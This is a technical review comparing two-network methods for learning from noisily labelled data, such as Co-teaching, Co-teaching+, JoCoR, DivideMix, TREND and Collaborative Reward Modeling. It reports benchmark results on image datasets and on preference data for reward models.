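Han and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, after changing some of the training labels. They trained for 200 epochs and averaged test accuracy over the last ten, in per cent:

| Method | 45% pair noise | 50% symmetric noise | 20% symmetric noise |
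|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.5 | 66.1 | 94.1 |
| F-correction | 0.2 | 79.6 | 98.8 |
| Decoupling | 58.0 | 81.2 | 95.7 |
| Self-paced MentorNet | 80.9 | 90.1 | 96.7 |
| Co-teaching | 87.6 | 91.3 | 97.3 |

Co-teaching did best at the two high noise rates. Under pair noise, where 55% of the labels were correct, ordinary training and Decoupling scored only slightly above 55%, so the networks had largely reproduced the errors. Decoupling had the same label precision as ordinary training. Han and colleagues count this as a failure, although Malach and Shalev-Shwartz had predicted it.

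At 20% symmetric noise, F-correction did better than Co-teaching. Under pair noise, F-correction scored 0.2%, below the 10% expected from guessing, so its estimated confusion table must have shifted almost every digit to the wrong class. The comparison was uneven, since F-correction had to estimate its table from the noisy data while Co-teaching received the true noise rate.

Co-teaching did better when each network dropped a somewhat larger share of examples than the true noise rate. Under 45% pair noise, its accuracy rose from 87.6% to 97.9% when each network dropped 56% of the examples instead of 45%, probably because dropping more examples also removed wrong labels with fairly low losses. When each network dropped 68%, accuracy fell to 69.5%.

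Co-teaching's lead over MentorNet shows how much the second network added to small-loss selection. Under pair noise, its accuracy was higher by about 7 points on MNIST, 14 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100. Under symmetric noise, the lead was smaller, at 0.6 to 1.3 points on MNIST and 1.6 to 2.9 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST with symmetric noise, the two methods also had about the same label precision, so Co-teaching's small lead there didn't come from choosing cleaner labels.

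The methods differed even less on data with real label errors. The 2021 paper on fine-tuning with Co-teaching lists results for Clothing1M, a set of one million clothing photographs from shopping websites, many of them wrongly labeled. Ordinary training scored 67.2%, Decoupling 68.5%, F-correction 68.9% and Co-teaching 69.2%.

None of the MNIST tests corresponds exactly to preference data, which has only two classes. Preference labels with 40% noise are closest to the pair-noise test, where correct labels outnumbered wrong ones by only 55 to 45. But estimates of the noise in human labels are more typically 20% to 25%. At that level, correct labels have a clear majority, and the easier test, where F-correction did best, may be the better guide.

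## Should the two networks be kept different or made to agree?

In Co-teaching, each network trains on the examples that its peer found easiest. This helps only while the two networks make different mistakes, but they grow more alike during training. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) tried to keep the networks different by training them only on examples where their predictions differ. In *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020) instead penalized disagreement and reported better results.

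### Co-teaching+: small losses among the disagreements

To measure how alike the two networks become, Yu and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, ten times with each method. They compared the networks' class probabilities using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If one network gives an image a 90% chance of being a 7 and a 10% chance of being a 1, and the other gives 60% and 40%, the total variation is 0.3.

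Total variation fell steadily during training with Co-teaching but mostly stayed high with Decoupling, which discards examples on which the networks agree. Yu and colleagues concluded that Co-teaching gradually turns into self-paced MentorNet, in which one network selects its own examples and repeats its own mistakes.

Their method, Co-teaching+, first applies Decoupling's filter to each mini-batch. Each network then selects the share R of the remaining examples on which its own loss is lowest and passes them to its peer, as in Co-teaching.

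There are two schedules for R. One is Co-teaching's, which stops falling after T_k epochs. The other keeps falling after that:

R(T) = 1 − τ · (1 + (T − T_k) / (T_max − T_k))

With an estimated noise rate τ of 30%, T_k at 10 and T_max at 200, the share of examples kept, R, is 70% at epoch 10, 55% at epoch 105 and 40% at epoch 200. Yu and colleagues use this schedule for more realistic noise, where estimates of τ tend to be inaccurate and dropping extra examples is safer. By epoch T_max, the share of examples dropped is twice τ, so with τ at 50% the schedule would leave nothing to train on.

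In the earlier mini-batch of six preference pairs, the two reward models disagree only on pair 4, which has a correct label, and pair 6, which has a flipped one. If each model selects one of these, A selects pair 6 and B selects pair 4. After the exchange, A trains on the correct label of pair 4, B trains on the flipped label of pair 6, and neither trains on the other four pairs. Each model favours the disagreements where its own prediction matches the label, and because there are only two possible labels, the other model's prediction on those pairs must be the opposite of the label.

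According to the paper's appendix, Co-teaching+ didn't use the disagreement filter from the start on most datasets:

| Dataset | Training before the filter starts |
|---|---|
| MNIST and NEWS (text in seven classes) | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 of 200 epochs, with Co-teaching |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 of 200 epochs, with Co-teaching |
| Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) | 100 of 200 epochs, with Co-teaching |
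| Three "open-set" datasets | 55 of 100 epochs, with small-loss selection but no exchange |

If a mini-batch had too few small-loss examples among the disagreements, the software fell back on Decoupling and trained on all of them.

In the paper's accuracy curves for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and NEWS, Co-teaching+ finished ahead of Co-teaching at every noise level. The results on Tiny-ImageNet were less consistent. Test accuracy over the last ten epochs, in per cent, was:

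| Noise | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 35.6 | 45.5 | 45.6 | 47.7 |
| 50% symmetric | 19.6 | 35.5 | 37.1 | 41.2 |
| 45% pair | 26.1 | 26.2 | 27.4 | 26.5 |

At 45% pair noise, none of these methods did much better than ordinary training. The open-set datasets replace 40% of the CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of other things. On these, Co-teaching+ scored between 0.2 points below Co-teaching and 0.5 points above it. MentorNet, which uses a single network, was within a point of Co-teaching+, so keeping the networks different had little effect on these datasets.

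### JoCoR: a penalty for disagreeing

Wei and colleagues objected that the disagreement filter leaves few examples and doesn't ensure that their labels are correct. They started from the idea that two networks will agree on the right label for most examples and are unlikely to agree on a wrong one. Their method, JoCoR (joint training with co-regularisation), gives both networks a single loss:

joint loss = (1 − λ) × (A's loss + B's loss) + λ × (KL(p_A‖p_B) + KL(p_B‖p_A))

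Here p_A and p_B are the class probabilities from the two networks. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one set of probabilities matches another and is zero when they are identical. Its value can depend on which set is compared with which, so the formula adds the values for both orders. This sum is the co-regularisation term, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets its weight.

For a preference pair, the co-regularisation term simplifies to

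(σ(m_A) − σ(m_B)) × (m_A − m_B)

where m_A and m_B are the two models' margins. On pair 4, the margins are −0.5 and 0.5, so the term is (0.38 − 0.62) × (−1), or about 0.24. Flipping the label reverses the sign of both margins and leaves the term unchanged, so it measures agreement between the models but not whether they agree with the label.

JoCoR selects the examples with the lowest joint loss, keeping the share set by Co-teaching's schedule. It updates both networks on the same selection, so they don't exchange anything. If one network has memorised a wrong label and the other hasn't, the label still has a high loss for the second network, and the disagreement raises the joint loss further. Hacohen and colleagues found that networks memorise shuffled labels in different orders, so this should work well against random flips.

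The six preference pairs show how much depends on λ:

| Pair | Label | A's loss + B's loss | Co-regularisation term | Joint loss, λ = 0.5 | Joint loss, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 4 | Correct | 1.45 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 5 | Flipped | 5.63 | 0.01 | 2.82 | 0.29 |
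| 6 | Flipped | 1.91 | 0.34 | 1.12 | 0.42 |

With λ at 0.5, JoCoR selects pairs 1 to 4, and both models train only on correct labels. With λ at 0.95, it selects pair 5, whose label is flipped, instead of pair 4. Both models give the flipped label a very low probability, so their predictions agree, and at this setting their agreement affects the selection more than their high losses do.

Wei and colleagues compared four values of λ on MNIST at 50% noise. Accuracy and label precision both rose with λ and were best at 0.95, the highest value. Late in training, wrong labels probably had such high losses that even a weight of 0.05 was enough to exclude them.

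### The 2020 results

Wei and colleagues ran all three methods five times on each of the datasets with artificial noise. Their asymmetric noise affects only half the classes, so a 40% rate means that 20% of all labels are wrong. Test accuracy at the end of training, in per cent, was:

| Dataset and noise | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20% symmetric | 95.1 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
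| MNIST, 50% symmetric | 89.8 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| MNIST, 80% symmetric | 79.7 | 58.9 | 84.9 |
| MNIST, 40% asymmetric | 90.3 | 93.3 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 78.2 | 78.7 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 71.3 | 57.1 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 26.6 | 24.2 | 27.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 73.8 | 68.8 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 43.7 | 49.3 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 35.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
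| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 15.2 | 13.4 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 28.4 | 33.6 | 32.7 |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 68.5 | 58.8 | 69.8 |

JoCoR beat Co-teaching in every row, although at 80% noise on the two CIFAR datasets the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. It lost to Co-teaching+ only on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise, by 0.9 points.

These results support the disagreement filter more than the paper's argument does. Co-teaching+ beat plain Co-teaching in seven of the twelve tests with artificial noise, including all four that used MNIST or CIFAR-100 with 20% or 50% symmetric noise. Its worst result was on Clothing1M, where it finished 6 points below ordinary training's 64.7%.

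Wei and colleagues also tracked label precision. JoCoR's stayed high and kept rising on MNIST, while Co-teaching's peaked and then declined. Decoupling and Co-teaching+ were poor at selecting correctly labeled examples. But on MNIST at 20% and 50% noise, Co-teaching+ was more accurate than Co-teaching despite its lower label precision, so label precision doesn't fully determine accuracy. Perhaps the examples on which the networks disagree are harder, and the networks learn more from them.

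On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, Co-teaching was more accurate than JoCoR for the first 100 of 200 epochs, before JoCoR overtook it. This delay could matter for reward models, which usually train for only one epoch.

Wei and colleagues tested which part of JoCoR produced its gains by comparing four methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at 50% symmetric noise: a single network with small-loss selection, Co-teaching, JoCoR with λ at 0, and full JoCoR. With λ at 0, the two networks still share a selection but aren't penalised for disagreeing. This version was about as accurate as Co-teaching and had higher label precision, so adding the two networks' losses worked at least as well as exchanging selections. Its accuracy still fell late in training, as did that of Co-teaching and the single network. Full JoCoR's accuracy hardly fell on MNIST and stayed far ahead of the others on CIFAR-10. The gain therefore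 came from the penalty for disagreement (co-regularisation), helped by tuning λ on clean data.

### Why the two papers conflict

The papers disagree mainly about CIFAR-10, where they also used different networks. Both used a simple two-layer network on MNIST and a seven-layer one on CIFAR-100, and both found that Co-teaching+ beat Co-teaching on these two datasets at 20% and 50% symmetric noise. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers (layers that detect local patterns in an image), while Wei and colleagues used the seven-layer network. With the larger network, Co-teaching+ scored 14 points lower than Co-teaching at 50% noise.

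This is likely because more capable networks agree on more images, so fewer pass the filter. If two networks disagree on 10% of a mini-batch of 128, about 13 images remain. Each network then selects about 6 at 50% noise, but only 2 or 3 at 80% noise. Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse of Co-teaching+ at 80% noise to this shortage. The 80% results contradict *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), which describes Co-teaching+ as more robust than Co-teaching in extremely noisy conditions.

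The warm-up may have mattered too. Wei and colleagues say they ran the other methods with default parameters but don't mention a warm-up for Co-teaching+. Yu and colleagues hadn't tested Clothing1M, so there was no recommended warm-up for it, and training on it lasted only 15 epochs.

The examples the networks disagree on may also have worse labels than the rest. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Private Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Noisy Labels*, describe three stages of training. At first, the networks disagree at random. They then learn the correctly labelled examples and agree on those, but their predictions on mislabelled examples still vary. As a result, wrong labels become more common among the disagreements. Finally, the networks memorise the wrong labels too and agree on nearly everything.

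This conflicts with Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's argument that the noise rate among disagreements stays constant. Their argument holds only if a network's prediction for an example doesn't depend on that example's label, which stops being true after the network has trained on the same label several times.

Measurements in *Robust Collaborative Learning with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2020) support the three-stage account. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, only 40.5% of the labels that Decoupling trained on were correct, compared with 50.3% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 42.9% and 50.0%. The differences were smaller with pair noise, at 1 to 4 percentage points.

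Co-teaching+ then selects the examples with the smallest losses from this noisier set of disagreements, but it uses the noise rate of the whole dataset to decide what share to keep. If only 40% of the labels among the disagreements are correct and each network keeps half of the examples, at least a fifth of the labels it keeps are wrong, even if every correct label has a smaller loss than every wrong one.

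Yu and colleagues say that training on disagreements keeps the networks apart, while Wei and colleagues say that it brings them together, much as co-regularisation does. They can both be right. When Decoupling trains two networks on an example where they disagree, it pushes both towards the same label, so their predictions for that example move closer. But it skips every example on which they agree, so the networks converge more slowly than they would if they trained on everything.

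The MNIST measurement probably exaggerates how well the filter preserves useful differences. Two networks that are each right on 98% of digits can disagree on at most 4% of them, while two that are each right on 70% can disagree on up to 60%. In Wei and colleagues' experiments on MNIST with 50% noise, Decoupling reached 69.8% accuracy and Co-teaching 89.8%. Some of the differences that Decoupling preserves may therefore just be errors.

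### Later comparisons

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?*, reran all three methods from their official code. They reported both the best accuracy during training and the average over the last ten epochs. On CIFAR-10, in per cent, these were:

| Noise | Co-teaching, best / end | Co-teaching+, best / end | JoCoR, best / end |
|---|---|---|---|
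| 20% symmetric | 76.1 / 74.1 | 75.7 / 69.8 | 82.5 / 82.2 |
| 40% symmetric | 72.1 / 69.4 | 72.0 / 51.1 | 77.2 / 76.9 |
| 80% symmetric | 31.0 / 16.9 | 31.0 / 13.7 | 23.2 / 22.2 |
| 20% pair | 74.8 / 73.6 | 74.7 / 67.6 | 81.2 / 80.7 |
| 45% pair | 56.1 / 52.8 | 56.4 / 41.3 | 48.6 / 45.1 |

At their best, Co-teaching and Co-teaching+ were within half a point of each other in every row. Co-teaching+ then got much worse, losing 21 points at 40% symmetric noise. We'd expect this if wrong labels build up among the disagreements late in training. Stopping early would have removed most of the gap, though finding the right moment to stop requires clean labels.

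JoCoR ranked first in four of the five rows but did worse than Co-teaching at 45% pair noise. On MNIST, the three methods scored within a point of each other at 20% and 40% noise. The paper's Clothing1M figures for these methods come from Wei and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm the poor result for Co-teaching+.

Liu and colleagues also examined whether convergence is harmful. With 20% pair noise, the networks in Co-teaching grew more alike while their accuracy rose, and they did better than two networks trained independently. Co-teaching's accuracy was highest when the networks differed moderately, so the researchers concluded that the networks need some disagreement.

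But they don't describe varying the difference between the networks directly, and the same curve could arise even if that difference had no effect on accuracy. The networks are inaccurate and very different early in training, and by late in training they have become alike and memorised some wrong labels, so accuracy would peak in between.

Mutual label correction (MLC) adds a penalty that grows as the two networks' weights get closer together. Its final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.5% with 20% symmetric noise, 2 points above JoCoR, and 64.2% with 45% pair noise, 19 points above. MLC also corrects labels during training, so these results don't show that keeping the networks apart helped. To test that, researchers would need to hold everything else fixed and vary whether the penalty pushes the networks together or apart.

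Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared Co-teaching+, which adds the disagreement filter, with plain Co-teaching on a different kind of noise. Their labels came from a vote among many models, with random noise added to the vote counts to protect the privacy of the training data. On photographs of house numbers, Co-teaching scored 86.1% to Co-teaching+'s 79.8% at the higher noise level, and 92.8% to 91.6% at the lower. On small pictures of clothing, neither method was consistently better.

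JoCoR's large gains on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to satellite and aerial images. *On the Effects of Different Types of Label Noise* (Burgert, Ravanbakhsh and Demir, 2022) tested it on three datasets where an image can contain several kinds of land cover. Each label is a separate yes-or-no decision, so these datasets are closer to preference data than MNIST or CIFAR-10 are. The study also started from a pretrained network and trained for only 30 epochs.

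The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a model ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. On a dataset of tree species with no added noise, JoCoR scored 0.67 and ordinary training 0.63. When the researchers removed 30% of the correct labels and added as many false ones, JoCoR fell to 0.50 and ordinary training to 0.52. Two single-network methods scored 0.56. On a dataset of Irish land cover, JoCoR and ordinary training scored within 0.01 of each other at every noise level.

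Burgert and colleagues warn that JoCoR may reject difficult but informative examples on which both networks are unsure. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) reports results consistent with this. JoCoR fitted few wrong labels but failed to learn some of the correct ones, while Co-teaching fitted more of the correct labels than the other methods but also many wrong ones.

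### Disagreement early, agreement later

Sun, Xing and colleagues argue that the networks should be kept different at some points in training and made to agree at others. They use "disagreement", though, to mean that the networks select different examples, not that they predict different classes. In this sense, exchanging selections already uses disagreement, because each network trains on a set it wouldn't have chosen.

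To see whether this helps, they applied pair noise to 45% of CIFAR-10 labels and measured how strongly the mislabelled examples influenced each network's final layer. Their influence was weaker in Co-teaching than in a single network that selected its own examples, and accumulated more slowly.

Robust Collaborative Learning (RCL) trains three or more networks. Early on, each network trains on most of the examples that any of its peers selected. The method gradually drops the examples that only some peers selected, until each network trains only on those that all its peers selected. Agreement between trained networks is better evidence that a label is correct than early agreement, because untrained networks can share the same errors.

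The researchers compared RCL with a method that relies on agreement alone, using nine networks for each. On CIFAR-10 with 25% pair noise, both scored 83.2%. At 45%, RCL scored 78.3% and the agreement method 63.1%. With symmetric noise, the two were within a point of each other at 50%, but RCL led by 12 points at 70%. Early disagreement therefore helped mainly when the noise was severe. It made no difference at 25% pair noise, a rate close to the usual estimates for human preference labels.

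Using more networks also helped. With 45% pair noise, Co-teaching's two networks reached 72.8%, three networks with RCL reached 74.6%, and thirteen reached 79.2%. Training extra reward models would take a lot of compute, because they are much larger than these image networks.

### DivideMix: relabelling instead of dropping

All these selection methods discard the example along with its suspect label. Zhang, Ma and colleagues instead removed only the label and used the picture as unlabelled data, which raised accuracy on house numbers from 79.8% to 91.5% at the higher noise level. They treated a label as suspect if the networks repeatedly disagreed with each other and both disagreed with the label. This rule can't work for preference pairs, because there are only two possible labels, so when two models disagree, one of them always matches the given label.

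Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, went further and generated new labels. Their method works as follows:

1. Both networks train on all the labels for a short warm-up, which lasts 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100.
2. Before each further epoch, each network computes its loss on every training example. The software fits two bell curves to these losses and calculates the probability w that an example belongs to the curve with the lower average loss. It treats w as the probability that the label is correct.
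3. Each network receives its peer's values of w. Examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the others become unlabelled.
4. For an example that keeps its label, the network trains towards a mixture of the label and its own prediction, w × label + (1 − w) × prediction.
5. For an unlabelled example, the average of both networks' predictions serves as the label.

The software also sharpens these new labels by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. Suppose a preference label marks response A as better, w is 0.6, and the model gives A a 20% chance of being better. The mixture is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, which sharpens to 0.82, so the new label still favours A but with less certainty. If the pair had lost its label and the two models gave A 20% and 40%, the average of 30% would sharpen to 16%, and both models would then train on a label that favours response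 B.

DivideMix combines the approaches of 2019 and 2020, keeping the two networks different and making them agree. Exchanging the values of w helps only if the networks make different mistakes, and averaging their predictions is more reliable when they agree for good reasons. Li and colleagues say that the networks stay different because they have different starting weights, training sets, mini-batches and target labels. The method doesn't need an estimate of the noise rate because the two bell curves determine how many labels to remove.

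Li and colleagues' method has difficulty with asymmetric noise. During the warm-up, the networks quickly fit the wrong labels and become very confident, so nearly all the losses are close to zero and the two curves can't be told apart. They deal with this by penalising confident predictions during the warm-up.

*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* reports that DivideMix reached 77.3% accuracy and Co-teaching 63.6% on mini-WebVision, a set of photographs collected from the web, with networks of the same design. Not all of this gain comes from using two networks, because DivideMix also averages predictions over randomly altered copies of each image and trains on blends of different images. Text has no exact equivalent of cropping or mirroring a photograph, so a developer would need another way to get these benefits for preference pairs.

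Unlike dropping examples, relabelling them with the networks' average prediction can also add a bias that both networks have learned to the training labels. *Synergistic Network Learning and Label Correction for Noise-robust Image Classification* (2022) is more cautious. It changes a suspect label only if both networks are confident and predict the same class, and it retrains them from scratch after changing a large share of the labels. Requiring agreement protects against errors that only one network makes, but not against a shared bias such as a preference for long answers.

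*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that Co-teaching and DivideMix fail in the same high-noise settings because both need wrong labels to be harder to fit than correct ones. Preference data may not produce two separate groups of losses even at moderate noise. Near-ties have losses of about 0.69 whether their labels are right or wrong, so they would fall between DivideMix's two curves or make them overlap.

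## Do two-network methods work on preference data?

Two studies have applied peer selection to preference pairs with flipped labels, and it helped in both. One used TREND to train simulated robots, and the other used Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM) to train language models. Each method also includes something besides peer selection, so the overall gains overstate what the extra networks contribute.

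### RIME: filtering by a loss threshold

Noisy labels are harder to filter in robot control than in image classification because there are fewer labels and the robot's behaviour keeps changing as it learns. A correct label can therefore have a high loss just because the reward model hasn't seen that kind of behaviour.

*RIME* handles this with thresholds on the loss instead of a fixed share of pairs to drop. Suppose the loss on every correctly labelled pair is at most ρ. The reward model then gives each correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so it gives a flipped label at most 1 − e^(−ρ). The loss on a flipped label is therefore at least

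−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.1, every flipped label has a loss of at least 2.35, and a threshold at 2.35 separates flipped labels from correct ones perfectly. But a near-tie has a loss of about 0.69 even if its label is correct. Once ρ reaches 0.69, the minimum loss for a flipped label falls to 0.69, and the gap between the two groups disappears.

In practice, RIME sets ρ to the highest loss among the pairs it trusted at the last update. It raises this threshold when losses vary widely, since this can mean that the robot is doing something new. This allowance shrinks over time, so RIME becomes stricter as training goes on, much as Co-teaching does. RIME reverses any label whose loss exceeds a second, higher threshold, and ignores pairs between the two thresholds. Reversing labels suits preference data because, when only two labels are possible, reversing a wrong one always corrects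 it.

Early selection errors can build up, so RIME also trains the reward model before any labels arrive. While the robot explores, the reward model learns to predict how unusual each situation is. On two walking tasks with 30% of labels flipped, this early training reduced the drop in performance when the robot switched from exploring to learning from preferences.

RIME uses several reward models, but it averages their predictions and selects pairs with the average. No model checks another's choices.

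### TREND: three reward models in a ring

TREND does have its models select pairs for each other. Huang and colleagues trained three reward models with different starting weights and data orders. In each mini-batch, the first model passes its lowest-loss pairs to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Each model passes on 60% of the pairs, whatever the noise rate. That equals the share of correct labels at 40% noise, but at 20% noise the method still drops 40% of the pairs, twice as many as have flipped labels.

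The robot also gets one to three expert demonstrations. It learns to imitate them before it starts collecting preferences, and it keeps training on them afterwards. The demonstrations train the policy directly, so they help even if the reward model is poor.

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three simulated robot-arm tasks: pressing a button, opening a drawer and using a hammer. They flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random and ran each experiment with five random seeds. With 40% flipped, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on every task. They compared it with RIME and PEBBLE, a standard method that doesn't filter labels, and gave both the same demonstrations as TREND. TREND led by nearly 40 percentage points on the button task, 60 on the drawer and 70 on the hammer.

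On the button task at 40% noise, PEBBLE without demonstrations failed completely. TREND's peer selection alone raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. Since TREND led by nearly 40 points on this task, the best rival with a demonstration must have reached about 50%. Peer selection therefore added about 40 points with or without the demonstration, and TREND needed both to reach 90%.

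Part of those 40 points comes from dropping high-loss pairs, which a single model can do. To isolate the effect of the exchange, Huang and colleagues had each model train on its own selections in the hammer task. The models did better than PEBBLE but worse than with the ring exchange. This is evidence that the exchange helps, although the comparison covers only one task at one noise rate.

The ring also selected much cleaner labels. With 40% of the labels flipped in the hammer task, about 80% of the labels used for training were correct. Out of 100 pairs, each model would pass along 60, about 48 of them with correct labels. This would remove about 28 of the 40 flipped labels and 12 of the 60 correct ones. If the remaining errors are random, the 60 pairs are as useful as about 22 clean pairs by the sample-size rule given earlier, compared with 4 for the original 100.

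Huang and colleagues also tested TREND with labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, an AI model that compared images of the robot's behaviour, so the errors weren't random flips. On the drawer task, 36.4% of the labels were wrong, and TREND succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for ordinary training with one demonstration. On the other two tasks, up to 50% of the labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly. Peer selection can't help when the correct labels no longer outnumber the wrong ones.

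*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels also contradicted the task's true reward in 60% and 55% of pairs in two datasets of a simulated hand handling a pen. The labelers may have been judging something other than the programmed reward, but a filter that treats the most common pattern as correct would still learn their standard.

Robot control methods can also tolerate label noise without extra networks. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) learns a summary of all the preferred clips together and rewards behaviour that resembles it, so no single label matters much. Its results stayed stable from 0% to 20% label errors, while other methods lost up to 73% of their performance on some datasets. However, some of those methods did better when there were few errors, and the tests stopped at 20%, the lowest error rate in TREND's tests.

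### Choosing which pairs to show people

Robotics researchers also use disagreement between networks to choose which pairs people should label, a method called disagreement sampling. Decoupling and Co-teaching+ instead look for disagreement among pairs that people have already labelled. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) forms pairs from clips drawn at random from the robot's experience. Several reward models predict which clip in each pair a person would prefer, and the person then labels the pairs on which the predictions vary most. The paper uses this rule because it reliably led to better robot behaviour than the alternatives.

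Disagreement sampling tends to pick near-ties because the same error in the scores produces far more disagreement when the clips are nearly equal. Suppose each model's estimate of the score difference can be off by 1 in either direction. If the true difference is 4, the models' predicted preference probabilities range only from 95% to 99%. If it is 0, they range from 27% to 73%.

Disagreement sampling can raise the noise rate. Suppose half the pairs have a true difference of 3, half have a difference of 0.2, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry rule. They mislabel about 5% of the first group and 45% of the second, so the noise rate is about 25% when pairs are chosen at random. If disagreement sampling takes 80% of its pairs from the second group, the rate rises to about 37%.

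Small-loss selection also conflicts with disagreement sampling. If two models predict different winners, at least one of them will have a high loss on the pair whichever answer the person gives. Disagreement sampling therefore spends the labeling budget on pairs that a small-loss filter is likely to drop.

RIME and TREND both use disagreement sampling, but their main tests flip every label with the same probability, so near-ties are no noisier than other pairs. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses a more realistic simulated teacher, which calls very close pairs equal, chooses according to the Bradley–Terry rule on the rest, and then flips some answers at random. Letting the teacher declare ties removes some of the noisiest labels.

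There are other ways to choose pairs. *CLARIFY* (2025) filters out many of the pairs that look hard to tell apart, then applies disagreement sampling to the rest. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) compares disagreement with information gain, which estimates how much a person's answer would reveal about the reward.

### How Collaborative Reward Modeling works

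CRM applies peer selection to language models. Zhang and colleagues first trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several epochs and recorded each pair's loss. They then trained new reward models on different halves of the data and used them to train language models. The half with the lowest average loss gave better results than the full dataset. On helpfulness, the language model trained with that half won 40.7% of comparisons and lost 21.6%, compared with 32.0% and 25.0% for the full dataset. The half whose losses varied most between epochs did worst, with 25.3% wins and 47.4% losses. In many of those pairs, people found it hard to tell the two responses apart.

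CRM uses this finding during training. It trains two reward models as follows:

1. At the start of each epoch, one model computes the margin on every pair, and the software sorts the whole dataset from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Both models go through the mini-batches in this order.
3. In each mini-batch, each model selects the pairs with the lowest loss and passes them to its peer, which trains on them.

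The third step is the same as Co-teaching, except that CRM drops a fixed share of pairs throughout training instead of following a schedule. Zhang and colleagues dropped 20% of pairs when they had flipped 0% or 20% of the labels, and 30% when they had flipped 40%. They suggest that developers estimate the noise by having experts or a stronger AI model relabel a random 5% of the pairs.

Sorting is meant to take the models from easy pairs to hard ones and keep them at a similar level. But a pair's loss depends only on its margin, so sorting by margin also sorts by loss and puts the most suspect labels, those with the highest loss, together at the end of the epoch. This weakens the peer selection. If a model ranked 100 pairs perfectly, with 60 correct labels first and 40 flipped ones last, dropping 30% of every mini-batch would leave 42 correct labels and 28 flipped ones, so the noise would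 still be 40%.

Real rankings separate correct labels from incorrect ones less cleanly. Zhang and colleagues trained for two epochs, and before the first epoch the models had learned nothing from the labels, so the early mini-batches should contain both. It is still surprising that sorting improves on peer selection alone. Sorting may help because developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so the suspicious pairs at the end change the weights less.

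### Where CRM's gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues tested each part of CRM on HH-RLHF with two Llama models of three billion weights. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent:

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Self-selection | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Ordering alone | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Peer selection alone | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
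| Both (CRM) | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

At 40% noise, CRM beat standard training by 9.9 points. Ordering alone gained 7.1 points, about 70% of that improvement, with a single model trained on every label, including the flipped ones. Adding peer selection gained another 2.9 points.

Peer selection alone scored slightly higher than ordering alone, but its 0.8-point lead at 40% noise may be chance. Zhang and colleagues report single scores without error bars, and when no labels were flipped, changing the share of dropped pairs moved accuracy by a point or two with no clear pattern.

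The exchange looks more useful. Peer selection alone beat self-selection by 4.7 points at 40% noise, in line with TREND's result on the hammer task. But it isn't clear whether the self-selecting model also used the ordering. If it did, filtering by its own loss made it worse than ordering alone, and the exchange adds more than 4.7 points.

Averaging two ordinary models doesn't explain CRM's gain. Without added label flips, two independently trained reward models scored 68.8% when averaged, while CRM's two models scored 76.4% and 77.6% separately. The tests on ANIMAL-10N didn't include this comparison.

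### Is the gain really about wrong labels?

On HH-RLHF, CRM's lead over standard training on RewardBench shrank slightly as more labels were flipped, from 11.1 points with no added flips to 9.9 points with 40% added flips. If CRM worked mainly by removing flipped labels, its lead should have grown. However, HH-RLHF already contains many wrong labels, so some gain without added flips is plausible.

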